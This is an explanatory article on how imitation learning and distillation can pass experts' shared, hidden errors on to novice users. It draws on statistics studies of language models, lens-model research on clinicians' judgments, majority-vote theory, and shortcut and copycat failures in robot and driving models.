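# Do models trained on expert demonstrations pass hidden expert errors on to novice users?

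## How an expert's error could reach a novice

Many AI systems learn by copying experts, a method called imitation learning. Engineers collect records of what doctors, drivers or robot operators did in many situations and train a model to act similarly in new ones. Much of the method's appeal is that a beginner can get something close to an expert's answer without an expert present. But experts make mistakes, some without knowing it, and the records include those mistakes. If the model learns these errors, it passes them on to beginners, who are the least able to recognize them.

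### A mistake that researchers and language models have in common

Researchers who compare two treatments usually report a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they saw if the treatments worked equally well. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is "statistically significant". A result at 0.049 is almost exactly as strong as one at 0.051, but many researchers treat the two as different in kind. McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, connected this habit with the emphasis on significance testing in academic training.

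Nine years later, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) put the same questions to language models in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*. One question describes a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B, with no earlier studies to go on. The models had to say whether a new patient from the same population would be more likely, less likely or equally likely to recover on A than on B, or whether it was impossible to tell. The best answer is "more likely", whatever the p-value. If one starts with no opinion about the drugs, the probability that A is better is 1 minus half the p-value, or 97.55% at p = 0.049 and 97.45% at p = 0.051.

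Researchers in the earlier studies did much better on this question when the p-value was below 0.05, and so did most of the models. McShane and colleagues asked each model the question 100 times at each p-value. ChatGPT 4o was right 100 times at 0.049 and 31 times at 0.051. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were right every time at 0.049 and never at 0.051. Adding the American Statistical Association's warning against relying only on a threshold lowered ChatGPT 4o's score at 0.051 from 31 to 10. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, was right every time at both values without the warning, but only 17 times at 0.051 with it.

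These models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the numbers are out of date. McShane and colleagues inferred that the models learned the error from human writing about statistics, which is full of it, but they did not trace any answer back to a training text. The error is still a good example because the people who make it include those a beginner would ask. McShane and colleagues describe a related study from 2002, in which Haller and Krauss showed psychologists and their students six false statements about the meaning of a p-value. Only 6 of the 30 staff who taught statistics, 4 of the 39 professors and lecturers who did not teach it, and none of the 44 students marked all six as false.

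### What the model learns to copy

A *demonstration* is a recorded example of what an expert did or answered in a given situation, for use as training data. The person whose behavior goes into the record is the *demonstrator*. (Sometimes the demonstrator is another model.) The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behavior cloning*, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe as supervised learning: the model sees a situation and learns to predict the demonstrator's action. Write $s_i$ for the situation in the $i$-th demonstration, $a_i$ for what the expert did there, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ for the probability that a model with settings $\theta$ gives to that action. Training then looks for

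$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

the settings under which the $M$ recorded actions are as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for whether $a_i$ was a good choice. If the experts prescribed the wrong drug in every case of a certain kind, the sum is highest when the model gives that drug a probability of 1 in those cases. The training procedure has then worked as intended. Similarly, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that human operators of robots overshoot turns and hesitate, and that a perfect imitation of them does too. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call the result a performance ceiling. Without a reward or another correcting signal, the learner cannot improve on the expert.

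Large language models are first trained on a version of the same objective, in which the "action" is the next piece of text that a human wrote. Their developers then add other kinds of training, some of which supply a correcting signal, so the ceiling applies less strictly to these models.

*Distillation* is closely related to behavior cloning. Strictly, it means training one model to reproduce another model's outputs, including how confident that model was. With behavior cloning, the learner would see only that the driver turned right at a crossroads, while with distillation it might see "80% right, 20% left". People also use the word loosely for getting human experts' knowledge into a model, though human experts seldom record how confident they were in each choice.

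The *novice* is the user who receives the advice but lacks the knowledge to tell reliably whether it is right. Whether someone is a novice depends on the task, so a surgeon who asks an assistant about tax law is a novice in that conversation.

### Which mistakes matter

A tired doctor reading X-rays on a Monday might miss a fracture that the same doctor would have caught on Tuesday. This is a *random error*, which varies between occasions or between experts and tends to cancel out in an average. Another doctor might read a certain harmless shadow as a fracture every time it appears. This is a *systematic error*, which recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case. If most of the doctors whose readings went into the training data learned to misread the shadow from the same textbook, they have a *shared error*.

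Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, makes the same division in a model of how judges score candidates. Each score consists of the candidate's true quality, the judge's consistent bias, and noise that varies from one judgment to the next. Part of the bias is shared by all the judges. Averaging over many judges removes the noise but not the shared bias, so shared errors are the main concern when a model learns from many experts.

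A *hidden error* is one that comparing a model's answers with the experts' answers cannot reveal, because the experts' answers contain the same error. Errors that experts share are hidden from almost any test that uses expert answers. An error that only one doctor makes can also be hidden if that doctor supplied both the training data and the answer key.

### Why agreement with experts is a weak test

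Researchers usually test a cloned model by holding back some of the demonstrations and counting how often the model's answer matches the expert's. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, points out that many studies take their reference answers from expert labelling and treat them as perfect. These answers are often far from perfect, and Foody cites disagreement between experts of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in the interpretation of satellite images. Depending on the kind of errors in the reference answers, a model can look better or worse than it is.

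Scoring models by their agreement with experts can favor a model that copies the experts' errors. Suppose the experts are wrong in 8% of cases and a model reproduces all their answers. It has 100% agreement but only 92% accuracy. A second model that gets those difficult cases right and matches the experts everywhere else would be 100% accurate, but its agreement would be only 92%. Choosing the model with higher agreement would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

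Most real cases lie somewhere between a perfect copy and an independent judge. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges are wrong together. They wrote it for two AI models judging the same false claims, but the algebra works equally well for an expert and a copy answering yes-or-no questions. If the two have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

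$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If the expert and the model are each wrong in 8% of cases and their errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), both are wrong in only 0.64% of cases, and comparing their answers exposes 92% of the model's mistakes. The comparison exposes 46% of them at a correlation of 0.5 and none at a correlation of 1. Behavior cloning raises the correlation because it trains the model to give answers that resemble the expert's.

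When two tests tend to miss the same patients, using one to evaluate the other can greatly inflate the published accuracy figure. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a new blood test actually detects 80% of infected patients. Its evaluators compare it with an older test that detects only half of infected patients and never gives a false positive. If the two tests miss patients independently, the comparison gives the correct 80%, but if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the new test appears to detect 96%.

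Finding a hidden error requires evidence other than the experts' answers. *Quality Action Assurance* (2026) checked examiners' spoken remarks in a virtual reality clinical exam against the system's log of what each student did. It found 104 errors, 53 of which affected grades, and correcting those 53 moved one student from fail to pass. In robotics, the equivalent is to let the robot attempt the whole task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends this because demonstrations may themselves contain errors, so matching them closely is not enough.

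Contradictions can sometimes reveal a mistake without an answer key. A judge who accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. The p-value experiment similarly exposes a mistake when a model changes its answer between 0.049 and 0.051. But as Gorbett and colleagues note, a judge who accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is consistent, so a consistency check won't detect the error.

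### The path from expert to novice

For an expert's mistake to become a novice's lasting habit, four things have to happen:

1. The expert makes the error in the demonstrations.
2. The model reproduces it on a new case.
3. The novice accepts the model's answer.
4. The novice keeps making the error after the assistant is gone.

The probability of the whole sequence is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on down the list. If any factor is zero the product is zero, so a break at any link stops the error from going further. Claude 3 Haiku, on the plain version of the drug question, is a break at the second link: the error was common in human writing and the model did not reproduce it. A break at the fourth link comes too late for the decisions the novice made with the assistant, though it does protect the later ones. (Models also make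 mistakes that no expert made, and those join the path at the second link.)

Being a novice matters at the third link, because someone who can't judge an individual answer has mostly the assistant's general record to go on. A good record is a reason to accept every answer, including the bad ones. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, write that people routinely accept answers from algorithms and that doing so is often sensible. McShane and colleagues make the same allowance for users of language models, which perform well on objective tests. Following a machine's wrong advice when one would have done better alone is called *automation bias*.

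In the fourth link, called *bias transmission*, a novice continues to make the assistant's systematic error when working without the assistant. This matters most where the assistant is also a teacher. People already use language models to teach statistical analysis, and a student who picks up the 0.05 habit from one could take it into a career.

### An invented example: 1,000 cases

All the numbers in this example are made up. A novice has 1,000 cases to decide. The experts all make the same error on 80 of them, which are of one recognizable kind, and the assistant that copied the experts is wrong on all 80. The experts and the assistant are right on the other 920. The novice working alone errs 30% of the time on every kind of case. With the assistant, the novice follows its advice 90% of the time and otherwise decides alone, with the same 30% error rate.

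| Kind of case | Number of cases | Novice's errors alone | Novice's errors with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts right | 920 | 276 | about 28 |
| Experts wrong | 80 | 24 | about 74 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 300 | 102 |

Overall, the assistant removes about two thirds of the novice's errors by passing on the experts' skill. On the 80 cases, however, it triples the novice's errors, to 74. Of these, 72 come from following the advice and about 2 are the novice's own. The novice would have got some of the 72 wrong anyway, so the assistant adds about 50 errors on net.

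The same pattern holds more generally. Let $h$ be the share of cases with the hidden error, $e$ the novice's error rate alone, and $f$ the rate at which the novice follows advice. The assistant changes the overall error rate by $f(h-e)$, which is an improvement whenever the assistant is wrong less often than the novice. On the affected cases, it raises the error rate by $f(1-e)$, here from 30% to 93%. This increase doesn't depend on $h$, so if the hidden error affected 8 cases in 1,000 instead of 80, the overall error rate would be lower, but each of those 8 patients would still face a 93% chance of error.

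An assistant can therefore help on average and still pass on the experts' errors, and evidence that it helps on average does not count against its passing on errors. A trial that reports one overall error rate will find only the benefit. Looking at the cases one by one may not help much either if the trial is small, because 50 cases drawn at random would include about 4 of the affected kind. Finding these errors requires examining each kind of case separately.

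Distrusting all of the model's advice is a poor solution, because lowering $f$ reduces the benefit as well as the harm. A novice who followed the advice only half the time would make 52 errors on the affected cases instead of 74, but 190 overall instead of 102.

The assistant's effect also has to be measured against what the novice would have done unaided. If novices got 95% of the 80 cases wrong by themselves, the assistant would raise their errors there only from 76 to about 80. If they got 5% wrong, it would raise them from 4 to about 72. The students in the 2002 study look more like the first group. None of them rejected all six false statements about the p-value, so an assistant with their teachers' misconceptions would have added few errors, although it would not have corrected the ones they had. The assistant does the most harm where expert training itself produces the error and an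 untrained person would have got the case right.

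## Which expert errors survive averaging

Psychologists were using equations to copy experts' judgments long before anyone trained a neural network to do it. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace proposed using equations to work out what a corn judge had in mind. By the 1960s researchers were fitting such equations to clinicians' ratings, and an equation often predicted the truth better than the clinician it was fitted to. They called this *bootstrapping* (unrelated to the statistical resampling method). The copy can beat the expert because it leaves out some of the expert's mistakes, though it keeps others. Another equation from the same research shows which mistakes it keeps.

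### The parts of a judge's accuracy

The *lens model* describes a judge who sees several numerical cues about each case, such as test scores, and gives a rating. The researcher also knows the truth about each case, and fits two weighted sums of the cues. One uses the weights that best predict the judge's ratings, and the other uses the weights that best predict the truth. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the following equation to connect them:

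$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

All the terms are correlations:

- $r_a$ is the judge's *validity*, the correlation between the ratings and the truth.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the truth and the weighted sum that best predicts it. It measures how much the cues can reveal when someone adds them up in the best way.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that best predicts those ratings. It is high if the judge applies the same weights to every case.
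- $G$ is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge gives the cues the right relative weights, and lower if the judge relies too much on some cues and too little on others.
- $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the ratings and of the truth that the weighted sums miss. A judge who correctly notices that two scores mean something special in combination has a positive $C$.

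Now replace the judge with the weighted sum that best predicts the judge's ratings. Write $\hat Y_s$ for its predictions, $Y_e$ for the truth and $\hat Y_e$ for the best weighted sum for predicting the truth. Regression guarantees that the remainder, $Y_e - \hat Y_e$, has no correlation with any of the cues. It therefore has none with $\hat Y_s$ either, since $\hat Y_s$ is just a sum of cues. With $\sigma$ for standard deviation, the validity of the copy is

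$$r_m = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y_s, Y_e)}{\sigma(\hat Y_s)\,\sigma(Y_e)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y_s, \hat Y_e)}{\sigma(\hat Y_s)\,\sigma(\hat Y_e)}\cdot\frac{\sigma(\hat Y_e)}{\sigma(Y_e)} = G\,R_e.$$

$R_s$ has dropped out because the copy applies the same weights every time, which removes random errors such as those from the judge's bad days and lapses of attention. $G$ remains, so if the judge puts too much weight on a cue, the copy does too. $C$ has also dropped out, and with it any real skill that a weighted sum can't express. The copy outperforms the judge when the gain in consistency outweighs the loss of that skill.

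### Twenty-nine psychologists and their copies

Goldberg tested this on data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 psychiatric patients, each with a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. They based each rating on the patient's profile of 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of these scores to each psychologist's ratings.

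| | Validity of the ratings | Validity of the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | .14 | .16 |
| Typical psychologist | .28 | .31 |
| Average of all 29 | .35 | .33 |
| Most accurate | .39 | .43 |

The best possible weighted sum of the same 11 scores had a validity of .46, which was .18 higher than the typical psychologist's. Copying that psychologist closed .03 of the gap, or a sixth of it. The other .15 came from wrong weights. The typical psychologist's $G$ was .68, which produces a shortfall of $R_e(1-G) = .46 \times .32$, or about .15.

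The improvement was small, but the copy beat its own psychologist in 86% of cases. It still did so in 72% of comparisons when Goldberg fitted it to only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest. But copies of poor judges were still poor, and the least accurate copy was far worse than the typical psychologist working without an equation.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists helped more than copying one of them. But if each psychologist had misjudged the cues differently, the mistakes would have largely canceled, and $G$ for the averaged ratings would have risen from .68 to about .98. It rose only to .72, so most of the wrong weighting was shared. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges have common misconceptions about a piece of information, a simulation of them will weight it wrongly too.

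A weighted sum that copied the averaged ratings was slightly less accurate than the ratings themselves (.33 versus .35). Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so copying could remove little more, and it lost the small amount of valid judgment that a weighted sum can't capture.

The "truth" in this study was itself a diagnosis, so any mistake that the diagnosing clinicians shared with the 29 psychologists stays hidden.

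### How much of the expert is in the copy

A copy with a validity of .31 has clearly learned something from the psychologist. To find out what, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan made 10,000 weighted sums for each of five tasks, choosing the weights at random but keeping each cue's direction correct. They also tried weighting every cue equally.

| Task | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
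|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (29 psychologists) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges at Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges at Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students (admissions committee) | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

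The copies beat the judges on all five tasks, but random weights did as well as the copies or better on most of them. For the admissions committee, random weights were much better, at .39 against .25. The committee's opinions about how much each cue mattered were worse than having no opinion, and the copy inherited them. (The last column is somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose those weights after seeing the answers. For the Illinois grades, weights fitted to half the students had a validity of only .57 on the other half.)

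Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. Knowing what to look for is still valuable, because no choice of weights could help a beginner who looked at the wrong things. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features of each biopsy, and then rated overall severity. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the coded features did predict survival. A model that learned to reproduce the doctors' severity ratings would therefore have been useless for predicting survival.

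### Results from other professions

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from predicting bankruptcies to forecasting hail. On average, the copies' validity was .07 higher than the judges', with a 95% confidence interval from .01 to .13. The copies did better on 42 of the 52 tasks.

Some copies did much worse than the experts they imitated. When clinicians estimated IQ from the Rorschach inkblot test, the copies' validity was .14 to .17 lower than the clinicians'. Under the lens model, a gap this large is possible only if the clinicians knew something that a weighted sum leaves out.

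How the researcher writes down the cues can affect what a weighted-sum copy of an expert leaves out. Dawes describes a study in which 43 loan officers used financial ratios to pick out which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their copies about 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their copies. Some of the ratios had extremely lopsided distributions, though, and when Goldberg rescaled them and fitted new copies, 72% of the copies beat the officers. A neural network can find such transformations by itself, so it should lose less of an expert's skill than a weighted sum does. For the same reason, it can learn mistakes too complicated for a weighted sum to reproduce.

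The evidence conflicts on whether copying helps experts less than novices, who presumably have more inconsistency to remove. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's simpler analysis, copying raised the validity of novices' judgments by .12 and of experts' by .03. After corrections for measurement error and similar problems, which were possible for only some of the tasks, the gains were .17 for novices and .22 for experts. Only one of the studies compared experts and novices on the same tasks.

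Wrong weights appear to reduce experts' accuracy more than inconsistency does. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) found that across 27 expert tasks $G$ averaged .57, $R_s$ averaged .83 and $R_e$ averaged .68. Multiplying averages is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an expert with these values would have a validity of about .32, ignoring $C$. Making the expert perfectly consistent ($R_s = 1$), which is the improvement that copying makes, would raise this to .39. Giving the expert the right weights ($G = 1$) instead would raise it to .56.

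$G$ varied widely around the averages, from .17 for experts in psychology to .61 in medicine, .89 for teachers predicting children's test scores and .92 in weather forecasting, although some of these figures come from only a few tasks. Feedback may be part of the reason. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while physicians, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, often never learn how a case turned out because the patient doesn't come back. If so, copying experts is safest in fields where feedback has already corrected their mistakes.

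### When a model learns every expert's answer

A regression gives one prediction for each case, somewhere in the middle of what the experts would have said. A *generative model*, such as a language model, learns how often the experts give each answer and then samples answers at those rates. If 30% of chess players blunder in a certain position, a model that copies them perfectly blunders there 30% of the time.

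Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model of this kind can outperform every expert it learned from. They assume unlimited data and $k$ experts who all face the same situations equally often. The trained model then gives each answer $y$ in situation $x$ with the average of the experts' probabilities:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

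In this setting, the quality of the model's answers is the average of the experts' quality, so plain imitation never beats the best expert.

The model can do better if it stops drawing from the whole range of answers. The *temperature*, $\tau$, controls how strongly it favors its most probable answers. In the proofs, the model gives answer $y$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\bar f(y \mid x)/\tau)$. At a temperature of 0.001, the model is about 22,000 times as likely to give one answer as another that trails it by one percentage point. *Low-temperature sampling* therefore makes the model give its most probable answer nearly every time, which amounts to holding a vote among the experts and giving the winning answer.

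Zhang and colleagues proved that a model sampled at low temperature outperforms the best expert exactly when the experts' most common answer is, on average, better than the best expert's answer. They give two cases where this holds. In the first, a single expert usually gives the right answer but sometimes picks at random. No wrong answer comes up as often as the right one, so the model always gives the right one. In the second, each expert knows a different subject and guesses at random on the rest. The guesses are spread across the possible answers, so the most common answer is the one given by the expert who knows the subject.

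With real data, the scatter in the expert's answers has to be large enough to see. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) included experiments on grade-school mathematics problems where the "expert" was another language model. When that model's answers were very noisy, plain copying did much worse than a method designed for noisy experts.

### Chess players who learn from weaker players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of text, and the models were given no board or rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500.

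At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about a 1500 level. At a temperature of 1, where they sampled from the full range of moves, they did not outperform the players they were trained on. The improvement came mostly from a few important positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably most of the time but blunder in different positions from one another.

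The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those players were too similar to one another. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 is not just random mistakes. In positions that came up often enough to compare, the stronger group's moves did vary less.

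That measurement is consistent with shared errors but doesn't establish them, because stronger players would also agree more if they found the right move more often. A model of this size may also be unable to play much above 1500, whatever it learns from. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown only that a model can remove errors, and that their results give no evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

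### One hundred experts and two questions

An invented example shows why it matters whether experts make the same mistake. A model learns from 100 experts who answer two questions, each with seven possible answers. On each question, 40 experts are right and 60 are wrong. On the first question, the 60 wrong answers are split evenly among the six wrong options. On the second, the 60 experts who are wrong all give the same answer.

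| | Most common wrong answer | Error rate, full range | Error rate, low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 10 experts | 60% | 0% |
| Question 2 | 60 experts | 60% | 100% |

The experts are equally accurate on both questions, and so is a model that draws from the full range of their answers. At a low temperature, the model is always right on the first question and always wrong on the second. (An image classifier similarly amplified a small bias in the human judgments it learned from.)

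The right answer wins if it is more common than any single wrong one, even if it falls short of a majority. If the 60 wrong answers on the second question had been split 39 to 21 between two options, the right answer would have won with 40, but with a 41 to 19 split it would have lost. A slight difference in how common a mistake is among experts can decide whether the model never makes it or always makes it.

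Low temperature also hides the disagreement among experts. If a model sampled from the full range of answers, someone who asked it the second question several times would soon get two different answers and might look into it. At a low temperature, the model gives the same wrong answer every time, so a novice sees no sign that 40 of the 100 experts would have disagreed.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that when there are only two possible answers, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right as the number of voters grows. Suppose experts are right 90% of the time on 92% of cases, and 30% of the time on the other 8%. A single expert has an error rate of 14.8%, and a majority vote among a very large number of experts lowers it to 8%. The remaining errors are all on the difficult 8% of cases, where voting raises the error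 rate from 70% to 100%.

Experiments with small language models show the same difference between random and consistent errors. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), models trained on mathematics with random errors factored 70.4% of expressions correctly, while models trained on mathematics with errors that followed a coherent pattern factored 38.3% correctly.

### Learning from the right specialist

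Averaging can remove a mistake that most people make if those people don't talk about the subject much. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with a language model and a large collection of facts about fictional people and places. Because the facts were invented, the model could learn them only from simulated experts, who knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the others.

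In the first experiment, each expert's false beliefs were random and independent of everyone else's. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

Abreu and colleagues say this is unrealistic, because people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. In their second experiment, they therefore gave the experts specialties and varied how closely the experts kept to them when writing. With enough experts, the model answered nearly every question correctly even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. It did better the more the experts kept to what they knew.

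For two experts $a$ and $b$, they show that the model can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0,$$

where $r$ is the quality of an expert's answer to a question and $g$ is the expert's share of the training examples on it. Roughly, the better expert on a question has to be the one who writes more about it.

Suppose 95 out of 100 people believe the same false thing about a rare disease, and each states it once. The other five are specialists who know better, and they state the truth 30 times each. The training data then contain 150 correct statements and 95 false ones, so the most probable answer is right even though 95% of the people are wrong. If the specialists stated it only ten times each, there would be 50 correct statements, and the false answer would be more probable.

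This is an important way for expertise to reach a novice, and it probably helps explain why language models know so much about specialized subjects. But the experiment tests shared misconceptions less than it seems to. As Abreu and colleagues describe the setup, the false beliefs were still random substitutions, so the specialists had to outweigh scattered errors, never a single popular one. Specialists also can't correct mistakes they make themselves, like the statistics teachers who misunderstood p-values, and these are often the errors that matter most for a novice.

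### How far real experts share their errors

Goldberg's data make a rough estimate possible. If $n$ judges have an average validity of $\bar r$ and their ratings have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ with each other, the validity of their averaged ratings is

$$r_{\text{avg}} = \bar r\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}}.$$

For the 29 psychologists, $\bar r$ was .28 and $r_{\text{avg}}$ was .35, which gives a $\bar\rho$ of about .63. If they had agreed only as far as each was right about the patients, $\bar\rho$ would have been about .08, so nearly all of their agreement was about something other than the correct diagnosis.

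The fraction under the square root is the number of independent judges the group is equivalent to. *Odds Law* gives the same formula for voters, and notes that this number can never exceed $1/\bar\rho$. With a correlation of .1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. With a correlation of .63, the 29 psychologists were equivalent to about 1.6, and adding thousands more would have left the validity of their average at .35. This was partly because they all saw the same test scores, which were a poor guide. But someone who used the scores well could have reached a validity of .46.

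But a single correlation doesn't determine how a vote will turn out. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), a review of the theory of voting with correlated judgments, points out that groups with the same correlations between pairs of voters can have very different majority accuracies. It matters whether the errors are concentrated in particular cases. Knowing that most experts hold some misconception isn't enough either. Only about a tenth of the professors and lecturers in the p-value study got all six statements right, but a group in which each person had an independent 32% chance of wrongly accepting each statement would do about as badly, and its majority vote would reject every false statement. To tell which mistakes would survive, one needs to know how many people accepted each statement.

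The language models that now give much of the advice do share errors in this way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this overlap is chance, since each question has only a few wrong options. A majority vote among the 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The study tested models, not professionals, but its results show that a majority vote can reject a correct answer that some voters gave.

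Many robotics methods for learning from imperfect demonstrations treat the imperfections as random noise. In *Demonstration Sidetracks*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 40 non-expert passersby in a university building. Each used a game controller to make a robot arm pick up a jar and pour a topping onto ice cream. Thirty-three succeeded, but about 48% of the recorded time was spent on what the researchers call sidetracks: exploring the controls, making mistakes, pausing, or moving back and forth to line up the arm.

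Fang and colleagues argue that the sidetracks follow a pattern, but their evidence varies in strength. They report that 59% of the mistakes happened within four seconds of a change from one part of the task to the next. Whether that is more than chance depends on how they measured the window, because a demonstration had six such changes and lasted 84 seconds on average. If the window extends four seconds on both sides of each change, it covers up to 57% of the time, so 59% is about what one would expect by chance. If it is four seconds long in total, it covers 29%, and the mistakes do cluster around the changes. They also found that 73% of the back-and-forth movements took place within 10 centimeters of a jar or the cup, which is to be expected because they had defined these movements as lining up with a target.

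The clearest pattern came from the controller. Each button or stick moved the arm in one way, and people used only one at a time in 75% of the recorded moments when the arm was moving, although going directly to the jar would often have required several at once. Trained operators might be better at combining controls, but they would use the same controller, and a shared tool is an obvious source of shared errors. A model that picks the most common movement at each moment would still use one control at a time, however many people it learned from, while a model that averages the movements might produce some diagonal ones.

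## Errors that copying adds to the expert's own

A model trained on an expert's demonstrations can also make errors the expert wouldn't. Demonstrations show what the expert did but not why, and they cover only the situations the expert encountered. The model may therefore act on the wrong cue, lack something the expert knew, or face a situation the expert never did. A novice can't tell these added errors from inherited ones. An expert checking the advice often could, so added errors are easier to find than errors that experts share.

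### Acting on the wrong cue

Suppose a neural network learns to drive from camera images that show the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network can match the recordings by braking whenever the light is on. But once the network is driving, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so the network does not brake for a pedestrian in the road. If the engineers mask the dashboard, the same network has to rely on its view of the road, and it drives well.

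De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) used this example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* to explain *causal misidentification*, in which a model treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. The brake light is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the expert's action in the training data without being the reason for it. (A clinical model that reads doctors' own actions as inputs can pick up similar shortcuts.)

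They also reproduced results from Wang and colleagues, who had trained two networks to drive in a realistic video game. The networks were identical except that one also received the car's recent positions.

| | Without recent positions | With recent positions |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert on new recordings (perplexity) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance driven | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Interventions | 1.30 | 2.94 |
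| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

The network with more information was better at predicting the expert and drove about half as far. An engineer who chose between the two by their agreement with the expert would have picked the worse driver. (Interventions and collisions varied a lot, so those differences are less certain.)

Giving a driving model the car's recent positions can make it drive worse, because they reveal what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. If the recording contains 100 decisions and the driver switches from the brake to the throttle once, a model that always repeats the previous action matches the driver 99 times out of 100. But when that model controls the car, it keeps braking and the car never moves off.

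Wen and colleagues call this the *copycat problem*. They expected it wherever an expert's actions change slowly and the model can work out the previous action from its inputs. They tested for it in six simulated robot-control tasks by training a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. The copies' actions were more predictable than the experts' in all six tasks, and in one task the prediction error for the copy was an eighth of that for the expert. Copies that were more predictable relative to their experts also tended to perform worse, and some copies of a running robot never started to move.

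Removing the input that a model uses as a shortcut doesn't always work, because another input may carry the same information. The flight controller in *Aero-VPA* (2026) copied its own last velocity command. When the researchers withheld that command, the controller used the measured velocity as a shortcut instead.

Recorded driving data also make the copycat problem hard to see, because what a car does next depends heavily on what it was already doing. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) introduces a test that takes one second of real driving and assigns it several destinations. Some of these require a turn or a lane change, so a planner that carries on as before can't be right for all of them.

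### Why more data may not help

Large datasets don't necessarily remove shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied robot-control models trained on a collection of more than a million recorded episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three of these models went for a Coke can instead. The collection combines many smaller datasets, each with its own rooms, camera positions and tasks. The look of the scene can therefore reveal which task the demonstrator was doing, so a model can learn to rely on the scene instead of the instruction.

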